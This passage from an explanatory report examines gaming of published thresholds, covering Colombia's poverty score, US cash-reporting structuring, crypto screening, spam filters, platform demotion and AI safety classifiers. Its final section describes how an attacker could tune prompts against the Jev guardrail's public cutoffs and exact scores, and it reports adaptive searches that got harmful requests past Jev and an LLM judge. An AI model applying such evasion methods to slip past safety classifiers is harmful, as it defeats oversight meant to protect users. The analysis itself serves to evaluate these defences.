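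The curve can also be too low if it is fitted to data that includes the gap left above a cutoff by people who moved below it. This exaggerates the excess. Nershi's curve includes the trades just above the threshold, but trades at exactly $1,000 pull it up, which has the opposite effect.

The operator of a safety classifier could look for bunching in the classifier's scores. The operator would need to compare them with scores from ordinary traffic, because a classifier that gives only ten different scores produces spikes even if nobody is trying to evade it.

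### A poverty score in Colombia

In the 1990s, Colombia began a Census of the Poor that gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100, based on its housing, utilities, education and household members. Urban families scoring 47 or below qualified for subsidized health insurance and, later, for other programs. The central government supplied the questionnaire and the scoring software, but municipal officials organized the interviews and processed the answers.

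Camacho and Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied how local politicians manipulated this system. The 2010 draft of their article covers about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003. In the early years, the distribution of scores had no clear break at 47. Sometime after July 1997, the government gave municipal officials the formula in a presentation and a pamphlet. In 1998 a sharp drop appeared exactly at the cutoff, with far more people just below it than just above. The drop grew over the following years.

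Politicians used the census to their advantage even before they knew the formula. Many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and the number of interviews rose steeply before mayoral elections. Once people understood that they needed a low score and officials knew which answers produced one, the manipulation shifted from the timing of interviews to the scores.

Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers, and most matched the recorded scores. The cheats had therefore mostly falsified answers rather than final scores, although a few municipalities recorded scores that the formula could not produce. They then looked for municipalities and months in which unusually many families had identical values on all four parts of the score, and found about 415,000 people with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 91% were interviewed after 1997, and 97% scored below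 the cutoff, compared with about half of the people in a 1993 national survey.

One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day. The records all showed a score of 31, the same answers about schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data entry person. Neither real similarities among poor families nor thousands of applicants lying separately can explain this. Some applicants probably did cheat, and there were stories of families hiding possessions or borrowing children, but officials must have done much of the manipulation. A designer who worried only about dishonest applicants might have trusted those officials with the formula.

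The case also shows a weakness in using bunching to detect gaming. Someone who sets 45,000 false scores at 31 creates no excess next to the cutoff of 47, so a smooth distribution there doesn't prove that nobody is gaming it.

Camacho and Conover tested several innocent explanations for the break. They counted the combinations of answers that give each score and found no jump at 47. Colombia's 1999 recession could have made more families poor, but the distribution was smooth when they applied the formula to household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had no reason to cheat. Interviews could also have shifted to poorer places after 1997, but the poverty level of the municipalities doing them did not rise significantly, and the mix of neighborhoods within those municipalities stayed roughly constant. Either change could shift the whole distribution toward lower scores but would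 hardly produce a sharp drop at one score in the year after officials got the formula.

In the six months before an election, the break was 0.18 standard deviations larger in municipalities whose previous election was one standard deviation more competitive. The researchers found no such link in two other six-month periods. Municipalities with more community organizations or newspaper readers had slightly smaller breaks, by 0.04 to 0.08 standard deviations, but this compares different places, so it is weaker evidence that public scrutiny helped.

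By a rough estimate, officials and others changed the scores of about three million people, at a cost of around 7% of the health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover leave open whether this did harm overall. The cheating was probably wasteful if the benefits went to people with political connections rather than people in need, but it corrected an error if the formula had misjudged poor families.

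### The $10,000 cash report

US financial institutions must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). The Treasury set this threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. According to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for Congress, the equivalent in 2023 would have been about $72,880. Inflation pushes more and more ordinary transactions over a fixed cutoff, just as an upward drift in a classifier's scores pushes more ordinary cases over its threshold. Institutions filed about 167 million reports in the ten fiscal years to 2023, and a threshold that kept up with inflation would have eliminated at least 90% of them. Law enforcement agencies had opened only about 5.4% of the reports through FinCEN's main system, though some agencies also keep copies in their own systems.

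Anyone with $50,000 in cash could avoid a bank's report on large cash deposits by depositing less than $10,000 a day. US law therefore makes it a separate offense, called structuring, to split transactions to avoid a report, even if the money is legal. Since 1987, banks have also had to add up the transactions they know one person made in a day.

Banks must also look for customers who spread deposits over a week, because adding up a single day's deposits doesn't catch them. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)* (2005) gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 on several different days. A bank has to file a suspicious activity report if such transactions total at least $5,000 and it suspects that the customer is trying to avoid the $10,000 report.

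This second detector changes the calculation for someone who wants to avoid attention. Say an ordinary cash report does the depositor harm c, getting caught for structuring does harm k, and the chance of getting caught is s. Splitting the deposit pays only if

s·k < c

If getting caught splitting deposits is ten times as bad for the depositor as an ordinary report, a 10% chance of getting caught is enough to remove the advantage of splitting. An honest depositor loses almost nothing from an ordinary report, so even a tiny chance of getting caught makes splitting a bad idea.

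The second detector would be much less useful if it also had a fixed cutoff. If banks looked only at deposits between $9,000 and $10,000, informed customers would stay below $9,000. The definition of structuring avoids this problem because it covers cash transactions in any amount, at any number of institutions and on any number of days, if their purpose is to avoid the report.

Officials from many law enforcement agencies told GAO that the $10,000 rule forces criminals to act in ways that make other kinds of detection more likely. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 suspected structuring activities a year from 2019 to 2023. If the officials are right, part of the rule's value comes from what people do to stay below the threshold, and counting how often anyone reads the reports required above it would miss that. But GAO's figures don't show how many of the suspected cases involved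 a crime or how much structuring the institutions missed.

### Whom the second detector catches by mistake

A bank can see the amounts and dates of deposits but not their purpose, and a shop that takes in $9,500 a day produces much the same pattern as someone hiding drug money. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the inspector general who oversees the US tax agency, the IRS, describes how IRS investigators seized bank accounts based mainly on transaction patterns. The inspector general could determine the source of the money in 278 sampled cases from 2012 to 2014, and it was legal in 252 of them (91%). Investigators established tax violations in only 21 of those 252 cases. The government kept $17.1 million in the other 231.

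Most interviews with the owners took place after the seizure. In 54 of the 229 interviews TIGTA reviewed, the owner gave a reasonable explanation, such as an insurance policy that restricted cash transactions to less than $10,000. TIGTA found evidence that investigators had considered the explanation in only 11 of these cases. Other owners said they wanted to avoid bank fees or paperwork, or felt unsafe carrying more cash.

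Whether these cases count as false alarms depends on what the detector is supposed to find. In 166 of the 229 interviews, the owner admitted to deliberately keeping transactions under $10,000. Many of these owners had probably committed the offense of structuring, so flagging them was a mistake only if the aim was to find criminal enterprises, which is how the IRS described the purpose of its seizures. The same ambiguity can arise with a safety classifier that flags attempts to get around it, since some people who reword a blocked request have a legitimate purpose.

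The sample contained only seizures, so it doesn't show the false-positive rate for the banks' reports or for cash customers in general. Investigators may have picked easy cases. TIGTA suggests that some prosecutors encouraged quick seizures followed by negotiated settlements.

Deterrence also fails if people know about the reporting requirement but not the ban on splitting transactions to avoid it. The government has to prove that a person knew about the requirement and meant to avoid it, but not that they knew splitting was illegal. The Supreme Court did require proof of that knowledge in 1994, but Congress then changed the law. A shop owner who has heard only about the $10,000 report may think of splitting as a way to save paperwork. An operator that adds a detector below a published threshold should therefore publicize the ban on evasion as widely as the threshold, or it will catch many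 people who would have obeyed the ban if they had known about it.

US authorities have since narrowed the second detector. In October 2014, the IRS stopped seizing legally earned money for structuring alone, except in special circumstances. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025), issued jointly with the bank regulators, states that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a suspicious activity report. The bank needs some reason to suspect evasion. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Streamlines SAR Guidance*, a Treasury official said that spending money to report legitimate businesses for structuring was inefficient and unnecessary.

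The thresholds may also change. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury is considering higher thresholds and may take into account how long a bank has known a customer. That would put less weight on the amount, which customers can easily change, and more on a history that takes years to build. Near the Mexican border, policy has instead moved toward lower thresholds. Blankenship's *FinCEN Expands Reporting Rules for $1,000 Cash Transactions* (2026) explains that certain money services businesses in Texas and New Mexico must now report cash transactions from $1,000 through $10,000.

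### Identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges

Banks rarely share their transaction data, but cryptocurrency exchanges publish theirs. In 2019, the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering, told its member countries to make exchanges screen customers for transactions of at least 1,000 dollars or euros. Some countries adopted this threshold, some required screening of every customer, and some had no rule by the summer of 2020. Nershi compared the three groups using trades of Bitcoin and Ethereum on 22 exchanges from July to early September 2020.

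| Screening rule | Trades just below the 1,000 threshold | Trades just below 500 or 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| From 1,000 upward | Excess in five of six groups of trades | Mostly no excess |
| Every customer | No excess | Some excess below 500 |
| None | No excess | Some excess below 500 |

The exception in the first row was Ethereum traded for yen, which had an excess below both of the other round numbers but not below the screening threshold of 100,000 yen. Trades can also pile up below a round number for other reasons, as they did below 500 on exchanges without a threshold rule. Even so, avoidance of screening is the most plausible explanation for the excess below 1,000, because it appears mainly where 1,000 is the screening threshold.

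The effect is easy to overstate. At Coinmetro, an exchange in Estonia, the excess of transactions in the range below the threshold was about six times the predicted number. Nershi describes it as nearly 59 times, based on a bunching estimate of 58.8, but the formula divides the excess by the predicted number for one bin, and the range contains ten. By the same correction, the typical estimates of two to three mean 20% to 30% more trades than expected, and the largest estimate for a whole group, about eight for Bitcoin traded for yen, means about 80% more.

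On July 10, 2020, the British Virgin Islands told exchanges to screen customers from $1,000 upward, which allowed a comparison over time. Among Bitcoin trades within about $250 of the threshold, the share in the $10 bin just below it then rose by 7.6 percentage points relative to unregulated exchanges. An average bin in that range holds 2% of the trades. For Ethereum, the rise was 3.4 points. Nershi found no similar change just below $500 or $1,500. However, the data cover only two exchanges in the territory and nine days before the announcement, and Bitcoin trades already showed some bunching by then. Nershi treats the result as supporting evidence.

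None of this shows who was avoiding the check. Screening was free and customers had to go through it only once, so criminals had more reason than most people to avoid it, but some customers may simply have valued their privacy. The trade records don't show whether a $990 trade was part of a larger sum or all the customer wanted to sell.

Exchanges were supposed to have a second detector here too. The international standard required them to assess their own risks, and later guidance listed transactions structured to avoid reporting as a warning sign. The bunching lasted for the full two months, so Nershi concludes that the exchanges were not dealing with it adequately, though two months is a short time to judge how they handled a new duty, especially in the summer it took effect.

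Nershi's proposed remedy is to screen transactions at random, with a probability that depends on their size. Suppose an exchange checks 2% of all trades below $1,000. Someone who makes one trade of $990 will probably never notice. Someone who moves $99,000 in 100 such trades has an 87% chance of at least one check:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Repetition usually helps an attacker against a random defense, but here it helps the exchange, because the launderer needs every trade to pass. The exchange loses this advantage if the launderer can abandon an account when asked for identification and open another. To prevent this, the exchange would have to freeze the money, report the attempt or recognize the same person across accounts, which would also hurt honest customers who forgot their documents.

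### Whether to publish the threshold

A published threshold lets people plan around it, check a decision and appeal if it is wrong, but it is easier to game than a secret one. Colombia has tried both. For its second Census of the Poor, which began in 2003, the government wrote a new formula and kept it secret, and it also restricted interviews before elections in some municipalities. Families could still guess that owning less would lower their score, and Camacho and Conover cite a later study that found manipulation by individuals in the second census.

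Secrecy also makes gaming harder for outsiders to detect. Camacho and Conover could look for a break at the cutoff and recalculate the scores because they knew both the cutoff and the formula. If the cutoff had been secret, or drawn at random for each family, they might have found nothing in the records.

Legal scholars disagree about how much the danger of gaming should matter. *The Algorithm Game* (Bambauer and Zarsky, 2018) describes automated decisions as a series of moves and countermoves, in which people change the features a system measures and the operator responds. Secrecy is one possible response, and the choice of response affects accuracy, fairness, efficiency and people's freedom to act as they like. On this view, an operator forced to publish its rule may just switch to another response, such as relying on traits that people can't change, which could be less fair than secrecy.

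The best argument against secrecy is that it works least well against those who most want to cheat. Colombia's officials had the formula because they ran the system. An attacker who can try repeatedly soon finds a hidden threshold, while an honest applicant who gets one decision learns almost nothing about it. Secrecy may therefore do little to stop a determined attacker unless failed attempts carry a penalty.

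Cofone and Strandburg (2019) argue in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* that operators exaggerate the danger of disclosure. In their view, the danger depends on how closely the measured features are tied to what the operator cares about, how easily people can alter those features, and whether the alterations lead to wrong decisions. If a driver slows down because an insurer tracks speed, the insurer's decision is still right because the driver has become safer. Disclosure does harm only if people can easily change the measurement without changing what it is meant to measure.

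The cases in this section meet those conditions. Splitting a deposit takes little effort and doesn't change where the money came from, and an official can change a family's recorded answers without making the family poorer. A safety classifier may meet them too, since rewording a request takes little effort and may leave it just as harmful. That is a good reason to hide the exact scores, but a much weaker reason to hide the list of prohibited subjects. Honest users can use the list to see what to avoid, while an attacker probably already knows that the system won't help with a bomb.

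*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to hold an operator to its rule without publishing the rule. Before making any decisions, the operator publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from its rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but the operator can't later substitute another rule without detection. For each decision, the operator can then supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed rule produced the result without revealing the rule.

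The same technique can cover random choices. An exchange that screened trades at random could publish the probability of screening for each trade size but keep the individual draws secret. It would commit in advance to a secret number and compute each draw from that number and a public one it couldn't control, such as a lottery result. Customers couldn't predict who would be checked, and the exchange couldn't quietly exempt a favored client. It also couldn't stop screening once the bunching disappeared. Without the commitment, an announced random strategy is hard to believe because the exchange would be tempted to stop at that point.

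But an operator can prove that it followed its rule even if the rule is bad. IRS investigators mostly acted within the law, and a perfect proof of compliance would not have revealed that 91% of the cases involved legal money. Finding that out required reading the files, which TIGTA did. It published the results but blacked out some of the investigators' criteria so that people couldn't use them to get around the law, which shows that error rates can be published without the detection rule. The audit required legal powers, and even TIGTA faced significant delays and found that much of what it asked for had at first been improperly withheld or blacked out.

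Keeping only the draw secret also complicates appeals, because two people with the same score can get different results and the only explanation is chance. That may be acceptable if the result is a request for identification, but it would be much harder to defend if one of two equally poor families lost its health insurance.

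## Spam filtering and content moderation histories

One of the best-known spam filters publishes its rules, scores and threshold, so spammers could start more easily than Colombia's officials, who could manipulate the poverty score only once they had the formula.

### A filter that anyone can test

SpamAssassin is free software that checks incoming email against hundreds of rules, each with a score. One rule might look for misspelled drug names, another for an impossible date. Apache SpamAssassin's *Adjusting Rule Scores* explains that the filter adds up the scores of the matching rules and marks the email as spam if the total reaches the threshold, 5.0 by default. An email with matches worth 2.4, 1.7 and 0.8 totals 4.9 and isn't marked as spam, but one more match worth 0.1 would bring it to the threshold.

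The developers of SpamAssassin version 3 set the scores by training a neural network to keep both false positives and missed spam low. Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned?* links to the full public list. The developers call the default threshold "quite aggressive" and advise internet providers to set a higher one. jmason.ie's *SpamAssassin 'required_score' Thresholds and Accuracy* similarly recommends a threshold at which false positives are much rarer than misses, since most people mind losing a real email more than seeing some spam.

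A spammer can install the same filtering software and test drafts on it repeatedly without penalty, because nobody else sees the failed attempts. Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues, in *The Underground Economy of Spam*, found criminals doing this. In August 2010 they got access to 16 servers belonging to Cutwail, a network of hijacked computers rented out for sending spam. Each control server automatically ran every new message through its own copy of SpamAssassin, and the customer could adjust the message until it passed. This is unusually direct evidence of deliberate adaptation, because researchers normally see only the finished messages.

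A private copy can't reproduce every filter, because a mail provider may use a different threshold, add its own rules or train the filter on its own users' mail. Spammers dealt with this by testing on real accounts. Kreibich, Kanich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, another hijacked network, in the winter of 2007–08. *On the Spam Campaign Trail* describes the test campaigns and email accounts they found, which were used to check that new messages got past filters. They also saw about 22,000 distinct message templates, far more than the number of campaigns, and took this as a sign of constant tuning.

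### Spam before and after a new rule

In 2006, Pu and Webb used SpamAssassin's tests to track how spammers built their messages over several years. Of 495 tests, 236 (48%) detected features that died out or nearly did, 64 (13%) detected features that persisted, and the other 195 showed mixed or erratic trends. Irwin and Friedman report these counts in *Spam Construction Trends*. They repeated the study on 169,274 emails and classed 51% of features as extinct and 31% as persistent.

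The two sets of percentages aren't really comparable. Pu and Webb didn't publish their method for sorting the trends, so Irwin and Friedman had to invent one, which counts a feature as extinct even if it was rarely present. They also used a newer SpamAssassin, which included only 383 of the 795 tests in the earlier series. In any case, a feature can die out without anyone trying to evade a filter, for example if a spammer stops selling a product or switches to mailing software that writes its headers differently.

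Calais Guerra, Guedes and colleagues (2010), in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, used a better method to look for signs of spammers reacting to filters. They ran 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010 through six SpamAssassin releases, dated 2002 to 2009, using only the rules that examine the message itself. New rules generally matched the most spam around the time of their release and less afterward. The January 2007 release recognized more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the best result of the six, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007.

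Individual techniques varied a lot:

| What the rule looks for | Year of release | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message number | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line all in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer with a name made of four numbers | 2007 | 2% | 9% |

Deliberate adaptation by spammers would produce these declines, but so could the way developers choose their rules. Developers write rules for tricks that are common at the time, and a trick at its peak will tend to be rarer later whatever the filter does. In one supposed success, the decline also started before the filter had the relevant rules. Tricks that disguised words with HTML code began to decline around the end of 2003, and SpamAssassin first got rules for them in its 2004 release. Other filters may have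 started that decline.

A more convincing comparison comes from Microsoft's email service Hotmail, where 5% of spam in 2003 used one particular HTML trick. Hotmail and others began to detect the trick, and by 2004 it had disappeared. Over the same period, another HTML trick, which had many more variants and was harder to catch, rose from 7% of spam to 15%. Both tricks hid words from filters, so a general loss of interest in hiding words can't explain why the first one disappeared.

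Many spammers never adapted. In the data from Calais Guerra and colleagues, 41% of messages belonged to a group that even the 2002 filter release caught more than half the time, and that the two newest releases caught about 97% of the time. That group still made up around 20% of spam in 2010. A filter's recall can therefore change just because the mix of careful and careless senders changes. The messages came from spam traps (addresses set up to attract spam), so they probably overrepresent careless senders, since careful ones would try to keep traps off their lists.

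Careless senders are also a reason to keep old rules. SpamAssassin's developers removed 253 rules in the 2009 release, and in 2010 a growing share of spam was easier to recognize with the 2007 release than with the newer one. Calais Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers may have noticed the gap and gone back to an old tactic, though they have no direct evidence. They propose combining old and new filters.

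### Adding innocent words

A controlled experiment can measure how much effort an attack takes, which the histories can't show. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many harmless words a spammer has to add to a blocked message to get it through. They trained two filters on 500,000 emails that Hotmail users had labeled, and tested them on 10,000 emails from the first week of May 2004. Both filters were linear classifiers with a weight for each word. One used naive Bayes, the most popular method at the time. The other used maximum entropy, which sets all the weights together, and missed 31% less spam at the same false-positive rate.

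Lowd and Meek rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam was exactly 1 above the threshold. A word with a weight of −0.05 then covers a twentieth of the distance, and words that add up to −1 get half of the blocked spam through. The number of words needed depended on what the attacker could find out:

| Attacker | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses from public texts | 112 words | 149 words |
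| Quick search | 59 words, after 3,083 test messages | 20 words, after 4,262 |
| Thorough search | 29 words, after 61,982 test messages | 9 words, after 68,987 |

Random dictionary words were worse than useless. So many spammers had already tried them that they made a message look more like spam.

The more accurate filter was harder to beat by guesswork but much easier to beat by sending test messages, because it gave some words very large negative weights. An attacker who found those words needed only a few of them. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 test messages reasonable for a spammer who wants to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts.

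The filters had a false-positive rate of 10%, far above what a mail provider would accept, though some of the apparent errors were messages that users had mislabeled. A realistic limit would have made the attack easier. When Lowd and Meek briefly tried 5%, the filters were more vulnerable, as expected, because the threshold was higher and a spam message's score didn't have to drop as far to get below it.

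Lowd and Meek also tested retraining. When spam was altered with words from a list of 1,000, naive Bayes blocked 63% to 87% less of it, and maximum entropy blocked over 99% less. After retraining on examples of the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack, but the attacker kept using the same list and never got to search for new words. Lowd and Meek also gave the new examples extra weight and chose how much by checking results on the test data, which makes the results look better than they would on new data. They hoped filters could retrain faster than spammers could find new words. They expected that randomizing the filter's answers would help little, since attackers could repeat their tests and average out the randomness.

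### From the message to the sender

Email providers began updating their filters faster. Microsoft trained its early filter on mail that 20 people had labeled by hand, then went many months without updating it. By 2007, more than 100,000 Hotmail volunteers a day were each labeling a message as spam or legitimate, and Microsoft could train a new filter in about an hour. This speed seems to have been necessary, since spammers got around some of Hotmail's new anti-spam techniques within a week.

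Attackers can also exploit filters that learn from users. In experiments on SpamBayes, another free filter, an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make the filter unusable by training it to treat ordinary words as signs of spam.

Filters also came to rely more on who sent a message. A spammer can rewrite an email in seconds, but needs a new computer or network address to escape a bad reputation. Cutwail's computers regularly checked whether they were on public blacklists. According to the network's own records, 13% were listed within an hour of coming online, 46% within three hours and 90% within about 18. Mail servers accepted only 30% of the messages Cutwail tried to send. More than half of the failures were due to addresses that didn't exist, and 17% were due to blacklisting.

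Yet Cutwail got more than 500 billion messages accepted between June 2009 and August 2010. Its operators kept adding newly infected computers, and Stone-Gross and colleagues observed about 2.5 million addresses over the period they measured. Reputation makes each attempt more expensive, but spammers could still afford to rent the computers.

### Gmail's complaint limits

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* tells bulk senders to keep the rate at which recipients report their mail as spam below 0.1% and never let it reach 0.3%. Bulk senders are those who send around 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Delivery worsens gradually as the rate rises, with some harm above 0.1% and more at 0.3% or higher. The one sharp step is that a sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven days in a row.

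These limits differ from SpamAssassin's threshold in what the sender can learn and change. Rewording an email helps only if recipients then react to it differently. A sender also can't measure the complaint rate in private, because doing so requires sending mail to real people, whose complaints count. Google shows senders their results in its *Postmaster Tools dashboards*, but these may leave out data on days with little mail to protect users' privacy, so someone testing with a few messages at a time may learn very little.

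Google also makes it harder to stay just under the volume limit. It adds up mail from all parts of a domain, much as banks have to add up a customer's cash transactions in a day. Once a domain qualifies as a bulk sender, it keeps that status permanently. A spammer could still spread mail over many domains, but each would have to build a reputation.

For small senders, the complaint rate is noisy. At 5,000 messages a day, the 0.3% limit is 15 complaints. If each message independently has a 0.2% chance of drawing a complaint, the sender averages 10 a day but reaches 15 by chance on about 8% of days, and has a 46% chance of doing so at least once in a given week. A sender with the same true rate and 100,000 messages a day would almost never reach the limit. Making most of the penalty gradual reduces the harm from this bad luck.

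A low complaint rate doesn't prove that mail is harmless. A convincing fake bank message may draw fewer complaints than a dull newsletter, and recipients rarely complain about messages already in their spam folder, so Google still has to judge the content. Checking whether senders bunch just below 0.1% or 0.3% would require the distribution of their complaint rates. Even if they do, it could be a good sign, since a company that stops mailing people who don't want its newsletter has done what Google intended.

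### Posts close to the line

Social platforms have to deal with posts that come close to breaking their rules. In a November 2018 note, *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement*, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that wherever the company drew the line, people engaged more with posts that came closer to it, even when they later said they didn't like the content (reproduced in correspondence released by the Dutch Ministry of Health, 2020). The pattern covered news, revealing photos and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

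Zuckerberg argued that moving the line between allowed and prohibited content wouldn't help, because the most engaging posts would then be the ones next to the new line. He said Facebook would instead train classifiers to recognize borderline posts, and would show a post to fewer people the closer it came to the line.

The reduction in views has to be large enough to cancel the extra engagement. Suppose an ordinary post gets 10 reactions per 100 views and a borderline post gets 20. With 1,000 views each, they get 100 and 200 reactions. If Facebook cuts the borderline post's views by 30%, it still gets 140 reactions, so its author still gains by approaching the line. A 50% cut makes the two equal, and only a larger cut leaves the borderline post with fewer reactions than the ordinary one. In general, if engagement per view rises as 1 + s, where s runs from 0 for an ordinary post to 1 at the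 line, views have to fall at least as fast as 1/(1 + s).

The cut also has to be gradual. If Facebook halved the views of every post with a score s above 0.8 and left the rest alone, a post at 0.79 would keep all its views and get 79% more reactions than an ordinary post, which would give authors a new cutoff to aim for. A gradual cut avoids this and makes classifier errors less damaging, because an error of 0.01 changes a post's views by at most one percentage point instead of determining whether anyone sees it.

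Zuckerberg's evidence about how readers responded doesn't show that authors deliberately wrote up to the limit of what Facebook allowed. Readers might respond to sensational posts in the same way even if no author had ever thought about the rules. Showing that authors adapted would require data on what people posted, ideally before and after Facebook changed a limit, and the note has no figures on this.

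### What happened after demotion

Zuckerberg reported only that photos close to the line on nudity received more engagement on average before Facebook changed their distribution. He did not say how much engagement changed. Engagement also falls automatically when Facebook shows a photo to fewer people, so a drop would not show that anyone had started posting different photos.

YouTube announced a similar policy in January 2019. According to YouGov, YouTube later said that people spent 70% less time watching borderline videos from channels they didn't subscribe to after it changed its recommendations. Much of this fall is again the direct effect of recommending the videos less. The figure also depends on which videos YouTube classes as borderline. About nine people evaluate each video that YouTube reviews, and their judgments help train the classifiers, but a video that the classifiers miss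 might not be counted.

Outsiders could check parts of this, because anyone can record which videos YouTube recommends. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (2020) cites two studies that found fewer recommendations of conspiracy videos and similar material. It then examines whether people also shared the videos less on Twitter and Reddit, using links posted there in the eight months around the announcement. Sharing of conspiracy videos that YouTube had stopped recommending declined on both sites. But sharing of all videos from conspiracy-oriented channels didn't change significantly on Twitter and rose on Reddit.

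The rise could mean that the channels or their fans promoted videos elsewhere to make up for lost recommendations, which would be deliberate adaptation. It could also come from new users on Reddit, or from events that conspiracy channels happened to cover. A record of links isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

Demotion is generally hard to study. Authors usually know when a post has been removed, but a demoted post stays up, and its low numbers might just mean that nobody found it interesting. *Do Not Recommend?* observes that public debate has concentrated on removal even though platforms now commonly use classifiers to reduce a post's visibility. *The need for greater transparency in the moderation* can only describe what platforms claim to do about borderline extremist content. Like secret eligibility rules, this obscurity makes the system harder to game but also makes decisions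 harder to appeal.

### A copyright matcher that fails suddenly

YouTube also uses automatic matching to find copyrighted music. In 2009, the programmer Scott Smitelli tested how much a recording had to change before the system stopped recognizing it. Smitelli uploaded many altered versions of one song, increasing each kind of alteration in steps. For several kinds, the system recognized the song up to a certain point and then missed a version that was only slightly more altered.

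A listener would hardly notice the difference between the last version the matcher caught and the first one it missed. A matcher that compares many small pieces of a recording could easily behave this way, for the same reason as the earlier classifier that counts 100 warning signs.

Smitelli saw only YouTube's decisions, so this explanation is a guess. The test used one song, so it doesn't measure the system's recall on ordinary uploads. It also doesn't measure how many uploaders were altering music on purpose. It does show that one person with an ordinary account could find points where detection failed.

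### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025 Meta announced that its systems would require much higher confidence that a post broke the rules before removing it. For less serious violations, it would generally wait for a user to report the post. Meta also dropped most of its automatic demotions and required higher confidence for the rest, which partly reversed the policy Zuckerberg had described in 2018. It made these changes because of the number of mistakes, estimating that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

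In its report for the first quarter of 2025, Meta said that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half. Meta measures remaining harm by prevalence, the share of all views that go to posts that break the rules. On Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08% for bullying and harassment, and from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% for violent and graphic content.

A higher threshold would produce changes in those directions, but halving the number of mistakes doesn't necessarily mean that decisions improved. If 15% of removals are wrong, cutting removals from 1,000 to 500 reduces mistakes from 150 to 75, but a removed post is just as likely as before to have been harmless. Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is more informative. Meta later put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram for the third quarter of 2025. Those figures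 suggest some improvement since December 2024, although the range estimated for that month was too rough to show how much.

The rise in prevalence also has several possible causes. Meta attributed the increase in bullying to a burst of bullying posts in March, and the increase in violent content partly to more people sharing it and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. It had also loosened some rules in January, particularly those on hateful conduct, so some posts no longer counted as violations. This change would lower both removals and measured prevalence even if people posted the same things.

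None of this shows that users posted more harmful material because they knew the threshold had gone up. If they had, Meta should have seen an increase in posts scoring between the old and new thresholds, beyond any general increase in harmful posts. Outsiders can't check for that increase without the scores. By the third quarter of 2025, Meta's published prevalence figures had also become harder to interpret. Prevalence rose again in several categories, and Meta said this was largely because it had changed how it trained reviewers and organized their work, which affected how they labeled the samples used to measure prevalence.

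## Safety classifiers in deployed AI systems

Meta keeps its classifiers' scores private, but some AI companies share theirs with developers. OpenAI's moderation service and Iris return exact scores, while Google's Model Armor and Azure AI Content Safety return only a few risk levels.

Companies say much less about the classifiers that guard their own chatbots. Anthropic publishes refusal rates and the false-positive rate it aimed for, but Claude users see only whether they get an answer. Publishing a false-positive target is fairly safe, because attackers can't use it to work out which messages will pass unless they can also see the classifier's scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarizes an internal report on safeguards and leaves out details that could help attackers.

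### A guardrail with public cutoffs

TypeSafe AI sells a classifier named Jev and publishes complete instructions for using it as a guardrail. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed these instructions exactly in *Same Attack, Different Judge*. Jev gives a probability for each of four questions, such as whether the message is a jailbreak attempt or a harmful request, and also rates the message's severity. If any probability reaches 0.35, the message goes to a reviewer. At 0.70, the system blocks the message, or sends it to a support service if the question was about self-harm. A severity rating of 2 or more turns a review into a block.

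Under the severity rule, a change of 0.02 can take the most serious messages from passing to being blocked. A message with a severity of 1 passes at 0.34, goes to a reviewer at 0.36 and is blocked at 0.70. A message with a severity of 2 also passes at 0.34, because severity counts only once another answer has reached 0.35, but at 0.36 the system blocks it without a review.

Li and colleagues sent Jev 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones written to resemble them. It flagged 79 of the harmful requests and 27 of the harmless ones, counting anything other than a pass as a flag. Five general language models given the same task flagged between 9% and 17% of the harmless requests. Ordinary traffic contains few such lookalikes, so an operator would see a much lower rate than 27%. The rate might not be much lower for users such as chemistry teachers, whose harmless questions may often resemble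 harmful ones.

An attacker can read the questions and recommended cutoffs, then buy access to Jev and see the exact scores. Scoring 2,000 drafts of 500 tokens each would cost about four cents, at $0.042 per million input tokens. The attacker is then in the same position as a spammer with a private copy of SpamAssassin, except that operators may have changed the cutoffs.

Jev nevertheless did fairly well in this test. An adaptive automated search got 5 of 50 harmful requests past Jev and 11 of 50 past GPT-6 Astra acting as the judge, a gap that could be due to chance. In another attack, 7 of the 79 flagged requests passed, all with low confidence, so sending low-confidence verdicts to a reviewer would have caught them. Jev did worse on phishing emails, which have no single feature that identifies them as phishing. It detected only 62% of them before anyone tried to disguise them.

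### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

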